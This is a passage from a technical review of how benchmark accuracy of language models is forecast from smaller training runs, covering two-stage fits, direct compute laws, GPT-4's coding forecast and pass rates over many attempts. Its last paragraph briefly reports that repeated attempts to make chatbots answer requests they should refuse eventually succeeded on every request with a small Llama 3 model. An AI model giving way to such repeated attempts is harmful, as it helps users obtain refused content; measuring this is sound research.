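The Brier score removes the step in accuracy, so the 2023 finding about LaMDA's jumps still stands. But the score is calculated from each answer choice's share of the probability, and cannot recover the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before it was compared with the wrong ones. Gains therefore look smoother on the Brier score but are not necessarily more predictable.

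Using a continuous metric doesn't always remove the sharpness. Wu and Lo scored 56 models on MMLU with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct answer's share of the probability, and the results still rose sharply after a long flat stretch. They then sorted the 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models had done on them. Scores on the hardest questions got worse with scale before they improved, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards, at about the point where the overall score began to rise sharply.

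The labels "easy" and "hard" should be read with some caution because they are based on the small models' own answers. Small models may have favoured the right answer to some easy questions by luck, for a bad reason, and part of the later fall may come from losing that luck.

### What averages out

Most people want to forecast a model's score on a whole test rather than on a single question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the ups and downs on different questions don't cancel out across a test. They give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three answers have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all the remaining 0.6. A model could therefore score 100% or 0% on a test of such questions with the same average probability on the correct answer.

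A share above one half guarantees a correct answer, and on a four-option test a share below one quarter guarantees a wrong one. Between these limits, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options, and it probably does not divide it evenly. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy in several languages, found that when several models get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer.

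Despite this argument, a test's average score may still change smoothly with scale. If answers flip between right and wrong independently of each other, the flips will largely cancel on a test with a thousand questions. A general change in how models divide probability among the wrong answers will not cancel, and nobody can work it out from the probabilities of the correct answers alone. But that change may also follow a smooth trend, in which case the average score will too.

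Average scores have often been quite predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge with a mean absolute error of only 0.7 percentage points, even though most questions on that benchmark had lost their close link with compute. On HellaSwag the error was 3 points. The average log-probability of the correct answer and the Brier score both tracked average accuracy closely. All these models shared a design and a mixture of training data, and the forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from test to test. *Universal scaling law* also fits smooth curves to average accuracy on HellaSwag.

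Whole-test accuracy may still be predictable, but the results for single questions show that a good forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of accuracy, especially if the test is short or the models come from different families.

### The author of the test picks the wrong answers

Accuracy also depends on which wrong answers the test includes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) kept the correct answers fixed and increased the number of options from 4 to 100. With 4 options and fairly easy wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro and EXAONE 4.0 32B both scored above 99.8%, so they looked equally good. With 100 options, Gemini scored 99% and EXAONE 71%.

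*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gets a similar effect without writing any new answers. It combines the options from five four-option questions into one list of twenty, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to 5%. If a model recognises the right answer, it will still get the question right, provided that no other option on the list is also correct. But a model that chose the right answer only because it rated the other three options as less plausible may rate one of the added options higher. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit". A forecast of four-option accuracy includes this credit, so it may overstate how often the model would recognise the right answer in a longer list.

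### Forecasting the wrong answers

The direct solution is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. For a thousand questions with four options each, this means fitting 4,000 curves, extending them and checking which answer has the highest predicted probability for each question. An average curve for wrong answers isn't enough, because accuracy depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than the most likely wrong answer to the same question. When those two probabilities are close, a small error in either curve can change whether the question is predicted to be answered correctly.

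Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, so the wrong answers may follow their own trends, which gives some hope of predicting them. But among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could accurately extrapolate the separate curves for correct and wrong answers.

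Very small models may also be a poor guide to which wrong answers larger models will choose. In *ADAGE*, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, chose option D 89.6% of the time, regardless of the question. Scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter should avoid this bias toward one letter, but not a more general lack of understanding.

Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the point where accuracy began to rise sharply, and averaged the two forecasts. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than a sigmoid fitted to accuracy. But they located the start of the rise by hand from a chart that included the larger models, so a developer with only the small models would not know where it was.

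In *DataDecide*, the comparison of 25 training datasets mentioned earlier, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) asked when wrong answers help a forecast and when they hurt it. They trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used the small ones to predict which of two datasets would produce the billion-parameter model with higher accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

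On five of the tests, the probability of the correct answer was a better guide at small scales than accuracy or any score that penalised probability on wrong answers. The total probability of all the listed answers did about as well. This makes sense if small models first learn the subject of a question, which makes every plausible answer more likely. But when the small models had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers tended to be better guides than the probability of the correct answer, which sometimes became a worse guide than before. Forecasters should therefore probably ignore the wrong answers in early experiments and include them in later ones.

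*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, without averaging those losses first. On 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Such a network may pick up patterns that no simple curve can fit, but it doesn't show which wrong answers make accuracy hard to predict.

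### Free-form answers and agents

When a model writes its own answer by sampling at random according to its probabilities, its chance of success is the total probability of all the responses that reach the right result. This total isn't divided by the combined probability of a short list of options, as it is in a multiple-choice test. In the earlier example, counting only the listed wording as correct, the chance of success would double from 2% to 4%, whatever happened to the wrong answer. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, the wrong answer matters again, because its probability of 5% is higher than the correct answer's 4%.

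Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts of how often a model's sampled answers are correct. They used Pythia models trained with less compute to predict the largest Pythia model's pass rate on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. The error in the logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at around 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast of roughly 3.7% or 6.7%.

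They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gave to a worked reference solution. The constants in the formula relating the two hardly changed, even when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target model. However, its forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. On harder competition problems, one of the key constants was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. It isn't obvious why the method works, since a model can reach the right answer in many ways besides the reference solution. These results all come from a single model family.

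Agent tasks differ even more from multiple-choice tests. An agent repairing a program takes a series of actions, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. There is usually no single correct text whose probability a tester could measure, and the agent can undo some mistakes, while others ruin the whole attempt. The 2024 paper suggests that open-ended tests may have their own steps between the loss and the score, but its experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, and the 2025 paper's experiments cover only mathematics problems.

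## Fitting benchmark accuracy from smaller training runs

Before a long training run, developers want to predict how the finished model will score on standard benchmarks. They can do this from smaller runs only if accuracy follows a formula that holds beyond the models used to fit it. Researchers disagree about how often it does. Some find a usable pattern in well under half of tasks, while others forecast accuracy on a list of benchmarks with an error of about two percentage points.

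### Two formulas in a row

Meta forecast some of the benchmark performance of Llama 3, its 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, in two stages. It first fitted a curve relating training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, and extended that curve to the planned model. It then fitted a sigmoid relating this loss to accuracy, and used it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. The loss falls smoothly, so a power law can describe it, and the sigmoid accounts for the floor and ceiling of accuracy.

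*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so there was good reason to test ideas on small models first. Meta also used these small models to predict how a large model would perform on different mixtures of training data. But it forecast accuracy on only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, as Bhagia, Liu and colleagues point out in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Accuracy on ARC Challenge was relatively easy to forecast because the finished chat model scored 96.9%, and a sigmoid is almost flat so close to its ceiling.

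Bhagia and colleagues tried the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 20, 40, 100 or 200 training tokens per parameter. From these they forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder cost less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Their first formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

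loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here the loss is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, and E is its floor. The second formula is the sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀)))

The constant b is the score from guessing, a is the gap between that score and the maximum, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The researchers fitted this curve to about 1,400 snapshots saved during training, plus one invented point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. The invented point represents the top of the curve on tasks where no small model had scored close to it.

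On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, both forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. These errors are small given that the targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

An error in the predicted loss can shrink or grow in the second stage, depending on how steep the sigmoid is at that point and on any error the sigmoid itself adds. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA was 18.5% off, but the predicted accuracy was only 4.7% off. On ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was 9.4% off, and the predicted accuracy was 17.5% too low.

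Using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the answers cut the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the same change raised the prediction error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer can't compare these errors to choose a loss before training the large model. Noise in small models gives some indication of which forecasts will be poor. Tasks whose loss varied most across the last snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model tended to have the worst forecasts, with a correlation of 0.82.

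The question format also matters, even when the questions and correct answers stay the same. Bhagia and colleagues had the models score the text of each answer. If the prompts had instead listed the options and asked for a letter, the ladder would have been useless, because models perform at chance in that format until they reach several billion parameters.

### Averages are easier than single tasks

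Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast an average over many benchmarks. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text and other data called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their second stage converts L, the loss on a held-out sample of C4, into an error rate:

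average error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The formula for exact match on arithmetic is a special case in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer. Gadre and colleagues instead estimated all three constants from data.

For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, a forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks came within 0.05% of the true value. The forecast was fitted to models that together used a twentieth of that model's compute. Forecasts for the corresponding models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb were off by 0.14% and 2.9%. A forecast for a smaller model trained on far more text, 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, was off by 3.6%. The 0.05% result was partly luck, because leaving the largest of the fitted models out of the second stage raised the error to 10.6%.

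Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate, depending on the training data. If the true error rate were 30%, an 82% miss would be about 25 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so forecasts of the average are fine for comparing two ways of training a general-purpose model, but they don't help someone worried about one particular ability.

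Gadre and colleagues also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points or more. They did this to measure "signal, not noise", and report that including harder tasks such as MMLU did not invalidate their results for the average. Still, the selection leaves out the tasks on which small models do little better than guessing.

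### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. They found that the score follows a straight line on 18 of them (39%) after an exponential transformation of the loss like the one above.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. In the first, larger models did worse, which is called inverse scaling. In the second, scores rose and fell as the loss improved. In the third, scores improved, but with too much noise for a fitted line to be of much use. The fourth showed no trend. In the fifth, called "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose, so a sigmoid described them better than a line.

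The 39% is the share of tasks whose curves have one particular shape, not the share of forecasts that came true. A breakthrough task counts as a failure here, even though the two-stage method of Bhagia and colleagues uses a sigmoid, which can describe a breakthrough. Lourie and colleagues reasonably count it this way because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Many of the models were also tiny, and a task that none of them can do will show no trend, even if larger models can do it.

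Lourie and colleagues' other main finding is that the choice of horizontal axis can change which training dataset looks better. Researchers often compare datasets by plotting benchmark scores against the loss on some common text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the common text came from C4. The order reversed when the common text was program code. On HellaSwag, the two datasets gave the same curve with C4 as the common text, but C4 looked much better with code.

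Changing the text used to measure loss doesn't change the benchmark scores. C4 is filtered English text, so a model trained on it is probably worse at predicting code than other models of similar general ability. Plotting benchmark scores against loss on code moves that model's point towards the high-loss end, where its score looks surprisingly good. Someone choosing training data from such a chart could pick either dataset, depending on which text they used to measure loss.

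Small differences in how researchers run a test also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre's models went up and down, while models from the DataDecide experiments followed a clean curve. The two teams used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. The software used to test Gadre's models also had wrong answer keys for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues plotted that benchmark only for completeness and left it out of their analysis.

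### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, leaves out the loss and fits accuracy to compute in one step. It draws on 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, A and α are constants for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy corrected for guessing:

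Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

The correction sets chance performance to 0 and a perfect score to 1. The team estimated chance on the multiple-choice tests by averaging the scores of ten very small models.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−α). Suppose Q is 10%. If α is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.63. The table also converts Q back into the ordinary score on a four-option test.

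| Training compute | −ln Q | Q | Score on a four-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.65 | 2.6% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 23% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 40% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% | 67% |

Q follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against compute on a log axis, and the curve is steepest where Q is about 37%. Unlike a logistic curve, which is symmetrical, it approaches 100% more slowly than it rises from zero. Plotting the logarithm of −ln Q instead of Q turns the curve into a straight line.

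This is the same form as the exact-match curve in the 2023 arithmetic model. In that model, exact match is p^L, and the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of model size. −ln(exact match) is L times that loss, so it falls as the same power of model size. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as in the main experiments here, compute grows as the square of model size. The law then also holds for compute, with half the exponent.

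A nonlinear metric can therefore follow a simple law of its own, so a forecaster doesn't have to replace it with a smoother metric. But the shared form doesn't prove that benchmark accuracy works like exact match on arithmetic. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, and the average of several such curves with different constants does not in general have the same form. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why their law holds, and say that its link to the mixture of question difficulties remains open.

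When the law was fitted to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much, its mean absolute error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The errors were 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.7 on WebQS, two tests of factual knowledge scored by exact match. The largest error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems also scored by exact match.

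The team compared this with a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023:

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Apart from the constant a, this is a power law with one exponent at low compute and another at high compute. The exponent changes around C = d, and f sets how gradual the change is. With six constants instead of two, the formula can fit a curve that bends, but it can't predict where the next bend will be if all the data come from before that bend.

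The broken law's average error was 2.5 points, slightly worse than the simple law's, and each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks. The broken law's error was much smaller on LAMBADA (0.4 points against 2.6) but much larger on ARC Easy (5.6 against 1.9), so these averages don't show which formula to use for a given benchmark.

### One stage or two?

Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-stage method on their own models. Its average error was 4.7 points with a sigmoid in the second stage and 4.4 with a straight line, compared with 1.5 for the direct law in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the predicted loss, which the second stage amplifies. They add that the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better than the direct ones did, as happened on ARC Challenge. Averaged over the benchmarks, however, the two-stage curves fitted the smaller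 models worse too, so amplified errors may not fully explain the gap.

The gap between fit and forecast accuracy is clearer for the broken law, which had the closest average fit to the smaller models of all four methods but made worse forecasts than the simple law.

Bhagia and colleagues, by contrast, got better predictions by estimating the loss first. When they predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error rose from about 4 points to more than 30. Their targets were much further from the fitted models in compute than Krajewski's were, and had roughly 400 to 600 training tokens per parameter, when no ladder model had more than 200. Krajewski's main law assumes a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included ratios of up to 160. Skipping the loss seems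 to work well when extrapolating a short distance, but it isn't clear that it would over a long one.

### How 39% and two points can both be right

The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and left runs within 5 points of chance out of the fit. In the worked example, that would remove the first row of the table, which is in the range where the disputed jumps start. The 46 tasks included many on which small models had barely begun to improve.

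Distance matters as well, and the studies differ widely in it.

| Study | What it forecast | Compute of the furthest target, relative to the largest fitted run | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 single benchmarks | 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | About 32 times | 0.05% to 3.6% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 8 single benchmarks | About 200 times | About 4 points |

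Even the furthest of Krajewski's targets used only about a thousandth of Llama 3's compute.

The third difference is how much the researchers held fixed. Krajewski's main runs all used the same design and the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code. When the team trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, which no formula fitted to the main runs would have predicted.

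Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the same point about loss in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or design. This no longer holds when the training data differ, so one would expect the CoQA reversal.

They also suggest that poorly chosen training settings hide regular patterns in small models. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Among models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. No reliable scaling law for the loss was visible with 4 or 16 settings tried per size, but an accurate one appeared with 256. Gadre and colleagues had searched 435 configurations, but at only one ratio of tokens to parameters, and reused the best ones at other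 ratios. Some of the irregular curves among the 46 tasks may therefore come from settings that didn't suit the model.

Even with good tuning, extrapolating far beyond the data is unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to several different samples of 128 runs per model size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further away, mainly because estimates of the floor varied widely between samples.

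### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to forecast accuracy, using 144 training runs across six model sizes and 24 datasets. The network was given each new model's accuracy over the first 20% of training and predicted the rest. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

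Forecasting the rest of a training run from its first fifth is easier than forecasting a large model from small ones, because the developer already has early scores from the model itself. The logistic curves didn't use those scores, but they did use the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Since each method used information the other lacked, the 1.57-point gap between them doesn't isolate the benefit of using a neural network.

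A simpler version of the network, which was given only the early accuracy and no losses on individual tokens, achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from applying a flexible method to the model's early accuracy. The full network also gives a range for each forecast, which was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end up with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

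### Models from many developers

An outsider forecasting the whole field can't hold the training recipe fixed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated how high the best models score for a given amount of training compute. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 openly available models, most of which other developers had trained further after the initial, compute-heavy stage. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute so that 98% of models scored below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

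They then fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A line drawn far too high would also pass this check, because 100% of models would fall below it, which is only two points off. They also used a second measure that penalises such a line, and that measure stayed stable on the same four benchmarks.

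Including compute improved the predictions only modestly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the sigmoid was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows whether the sigmoid holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

In mathematics, the fitted limit on accuracy at a given amount of compute kept rising as newer models exceeded it. Models with only initial training scored far below the limit in mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Much of the progress in mathematics therefore probably came from later training, which the compute axis leaves out.

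Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that one curve for all developers is inadequate for forecasting individual models. They give each model family its own starting level in several skills, such as mathematics and reasoning. Size and training data then raise those skills at rates shared by all families, and a logistic curve with a floor for guessing turns the skills into a score on each benchmark. A family's starting level reflects things outsiders can't observe, such as the quality of its data, so forecasters have to infer it from the scores of models in that family. For a new family, they know only the typical level until someone has tested its first model.

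## GPT-4 and coding problems: plotting the logarithm of the pass rate

OpenAI recorded a forecast of GPT-4's coding ability before the model had finished training. The forecast was based on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so it extrapolated about five times further than the one by Bhagia and colleagues. OpenAI chose an unusual score, the average logarithm of the pass rate, which can show progress on problems that a model still nearly always fails.

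A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at it that succeed. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks in Python. Each one describes what a function should do, and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes all of that problem's automatic tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits the average over problems with a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = A/C^α

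C is again training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. Krajewski's law for benchmark accuracy has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of the average accuracy, while OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It plotted the results for only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 landed very close to the predicted curve. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. One possible reason is that the formula has no constant term, so its predicted pass rates all approach 100% as compute grows. Anything that keeps a model slightly below 100% would matter most on the easiest problems.

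The forecasts are better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards, because OpenAI registered them using only information it had before training began. But OpenAI published no error figures, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because it did not disclose GPT-4's training compute.

The choice of problems also made forecasting easier. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore could not cover an ability that all the small models lacked, the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues. OpenAI supposed that the same law holds for the hardest problems but could not test this.

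The same document describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to decide whether it was worth making, based on the odds rather than the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A log or logit axis would not have helped the forecaster, because both keep scores in the same order and would still have shown a decline.

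### What averaging the logarithms shows

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model has a pass rate of 0.5 on one and 0.001 on the other. The geometric mean in the table is the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, converted back into a pass rate.

| Pass rates on the two problems | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.001 | 25.05% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 and 0.01 | 25.5% | 7.1% |
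| 1 and 0.001 | 50.05% | 3.2% |

In the second row, the model's pass rate on the hard problem is ten times higher. The ordinary mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean more than triples, because an average of logarithms, like a log axis, gives equal weight to equal ratios.

Taking logarithms also makes the curve simpler. Suppose each problem follows its own power law, −ln(pass rate) = a/C^α, where a is larger for harder problems and α is the same for all of them. Averaging −ln(pass rate) over the problems then gives another power law, with the average of the a's as its numerator, whereas averaging the pass rates themselves does not. If α differs between problems, the curve bends because the problems that improve most slowly come to dominate the average. This is probably one reason sorting the problems by difficulty helped.

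The third row shows the disadvantage. The third model succeeds about twice as often as the second, so a programmer who gets one attempt at each problem would much prefer it, but its geometric mean is less than half as high. The average logarithm also doesn't determine the ordinary mean. A model with a pass rate of 7.1% on both problems has the same geometric mean as the second model, but an ordinary mean of 7.1% instead of 25.5%. GPT-4 went on to solve 67% of HumanEval, a figure the published law doesn't predict. The law gives only a lower limit on the ordinary mean for the problems it covers, because a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary one.

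Schaeffer and colleagues tried a similar formula in their 2025 study of the Pythia models and found that it gave useful forecasts over about a 100-fold range of compute, compared with OpenAI's 1,000-fold. Unlike OpenAI, they took the logarithm of the average pass rate, kept the hardest problems, and used snapshots from unfinished training runs. They also added a constant to the formula, which shows how such a fit can go wrong. For single attempts at school mathematics problems, the constant came out at about 2. Under the formula, no amount of compute could then raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, although its training data included part of the benchmark's training set. The limit must therefore come from the Pythia models or the fit, not the problems.

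### Sampling until a success

To use logarithms, researchers have to measure very low pass rates. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model keep attempting a problem until it succeeded once or twice. If the model needs K attempts to succeed r times, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They capped attempts at 10,000 for a HumanEval problem and 100,000 for other tasks.

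The researchers trained two series of models, one on program code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. The models had between 36 million and 2.4 billion parameters, and the researchers used the smaller ones to forecast the pass rate of the largest. One method fitted a single curve to the average pass rate. The other fitted a curve to each problem and then averaged the forecasts. Where the small models had too few successes on a problem, the second method estimated the pass rate from the loss on a correct answer.

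| Task and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each problem separately gave better forecasts for the first three rows and a worse one for the last. The first-row forecast missed the true value by only 0.05%, but this was partly luck, since the same method missed by 19% on the film task. The forecast also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with about 2.5 times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

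The more useful result is that even the small models' pass rates were informative. With one attempt at each of the film test's 41 questions, even the largest model would most likely have scored zero, but when the models had up to 100,000 attempts per question, their pass rates lay close to a smooth curve.

At such low rates, lucky guesses become a serious problem. Hu and colleagues removed nine film questions because the titles were common words that a model could produce by accident. On these questions, larger models did no better than small ones. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would hide any small gain.

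Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upwards, because an early lucky success raises the average so much. If the true pass rate is one in 1,000, the average of 1/K over many repetitions is almost seven in 1,000. A simple remedy is to wait for a second success and use 1/(K − 1), which is right on average.

The number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the pass rate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for its first success, and one that succeeds once in 100,000 needs about 100,000. Measuring either rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 successes, and so 100 times as many attempts. In the Pythia study, Schaeffer and colleagues drew at least 16,384 attempts per problem from every model, and hundreds of millions in total. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of attempts needed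 by giving the small models hints.

Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that ask a model to copy an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as writing a date with exclamation marks between the numbers. On five of them, even with enough attempts to measure it, the pass rate rose faster with scale than the power law predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

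To explain sudden gains, the team suggests that a model has two ways of solving a task, and that the one which improves faster with scale eventually takes over. A formula based on this idea fitted the five curves better, but this is weak support because the formula also had more free parameters. Sudden gains are commonly explained by a task needing several steps in a row. However, the team proved that if each step follows the power law, progress on the whole chain slows down relative to that law, because the slowest-improving step eventually holds back the rest.

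### Many attempts at many problems

A pass rate of one in 1,000 can be valuable to someone who can make thousands of attempts and check them automatically, though it is worthless to someone who gets only one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a coding model fix real bugs in existing software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Across several models and tasks, the share of problems solved at least once rose in a regular way as the number of attempts grew by a factor of up to 10,000.

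The regular pattern was often a power law, which is surprising. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the probability that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about once in 1,000 times. But when researchers averaged over many problems, the failure rate often fell only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that both patterns occur in the same data and traced the difference to problems with pass rates close to zero.

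Let f(p) describe how the problems' pass rates are spread between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

average failure = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is tiny, so only the shape of f near zero matters. There, (1 − p)^k is approximately e^(−kp). Suppose that f(p) is approximately c·p^(b−1) for small p, where b and c are positive constants. Then

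average failure ≈ c ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is just a number that depends on b, so the result is a power law in k with exponent b.

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After k attempts, most problems with pass rates well above 1/k have been solved, and most with pass rates well below 1/k have not. The average failure rate therefore roughly follows the share of problems with pass rates below 1/k, which under the same assumption is proportional to k^(−b). Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially with k, but the average falls more slowly because there are always some harder problems whose failure rates have barely fallen.

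In the simplest case, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so b equals 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). The table compares this spread with a single problem whose pass rate equals the spread's average.

| Attempts | Failure on one problem with p = 0.5 | Average failure with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹% | 1.0% |
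| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average failure rate follows a power law for large k, the pass rates must be spread in this way near zero. One exception in their data supports the explanation. When testers repeatedly tried to get several chatbots to answer requests they should refuse, the failure rate followed a power law for most models but fell faster than any power law for Meta's small Llama 3 model. The testers eventually succeeded on every request with that model, so there was no long tail of nearly impossible requests.

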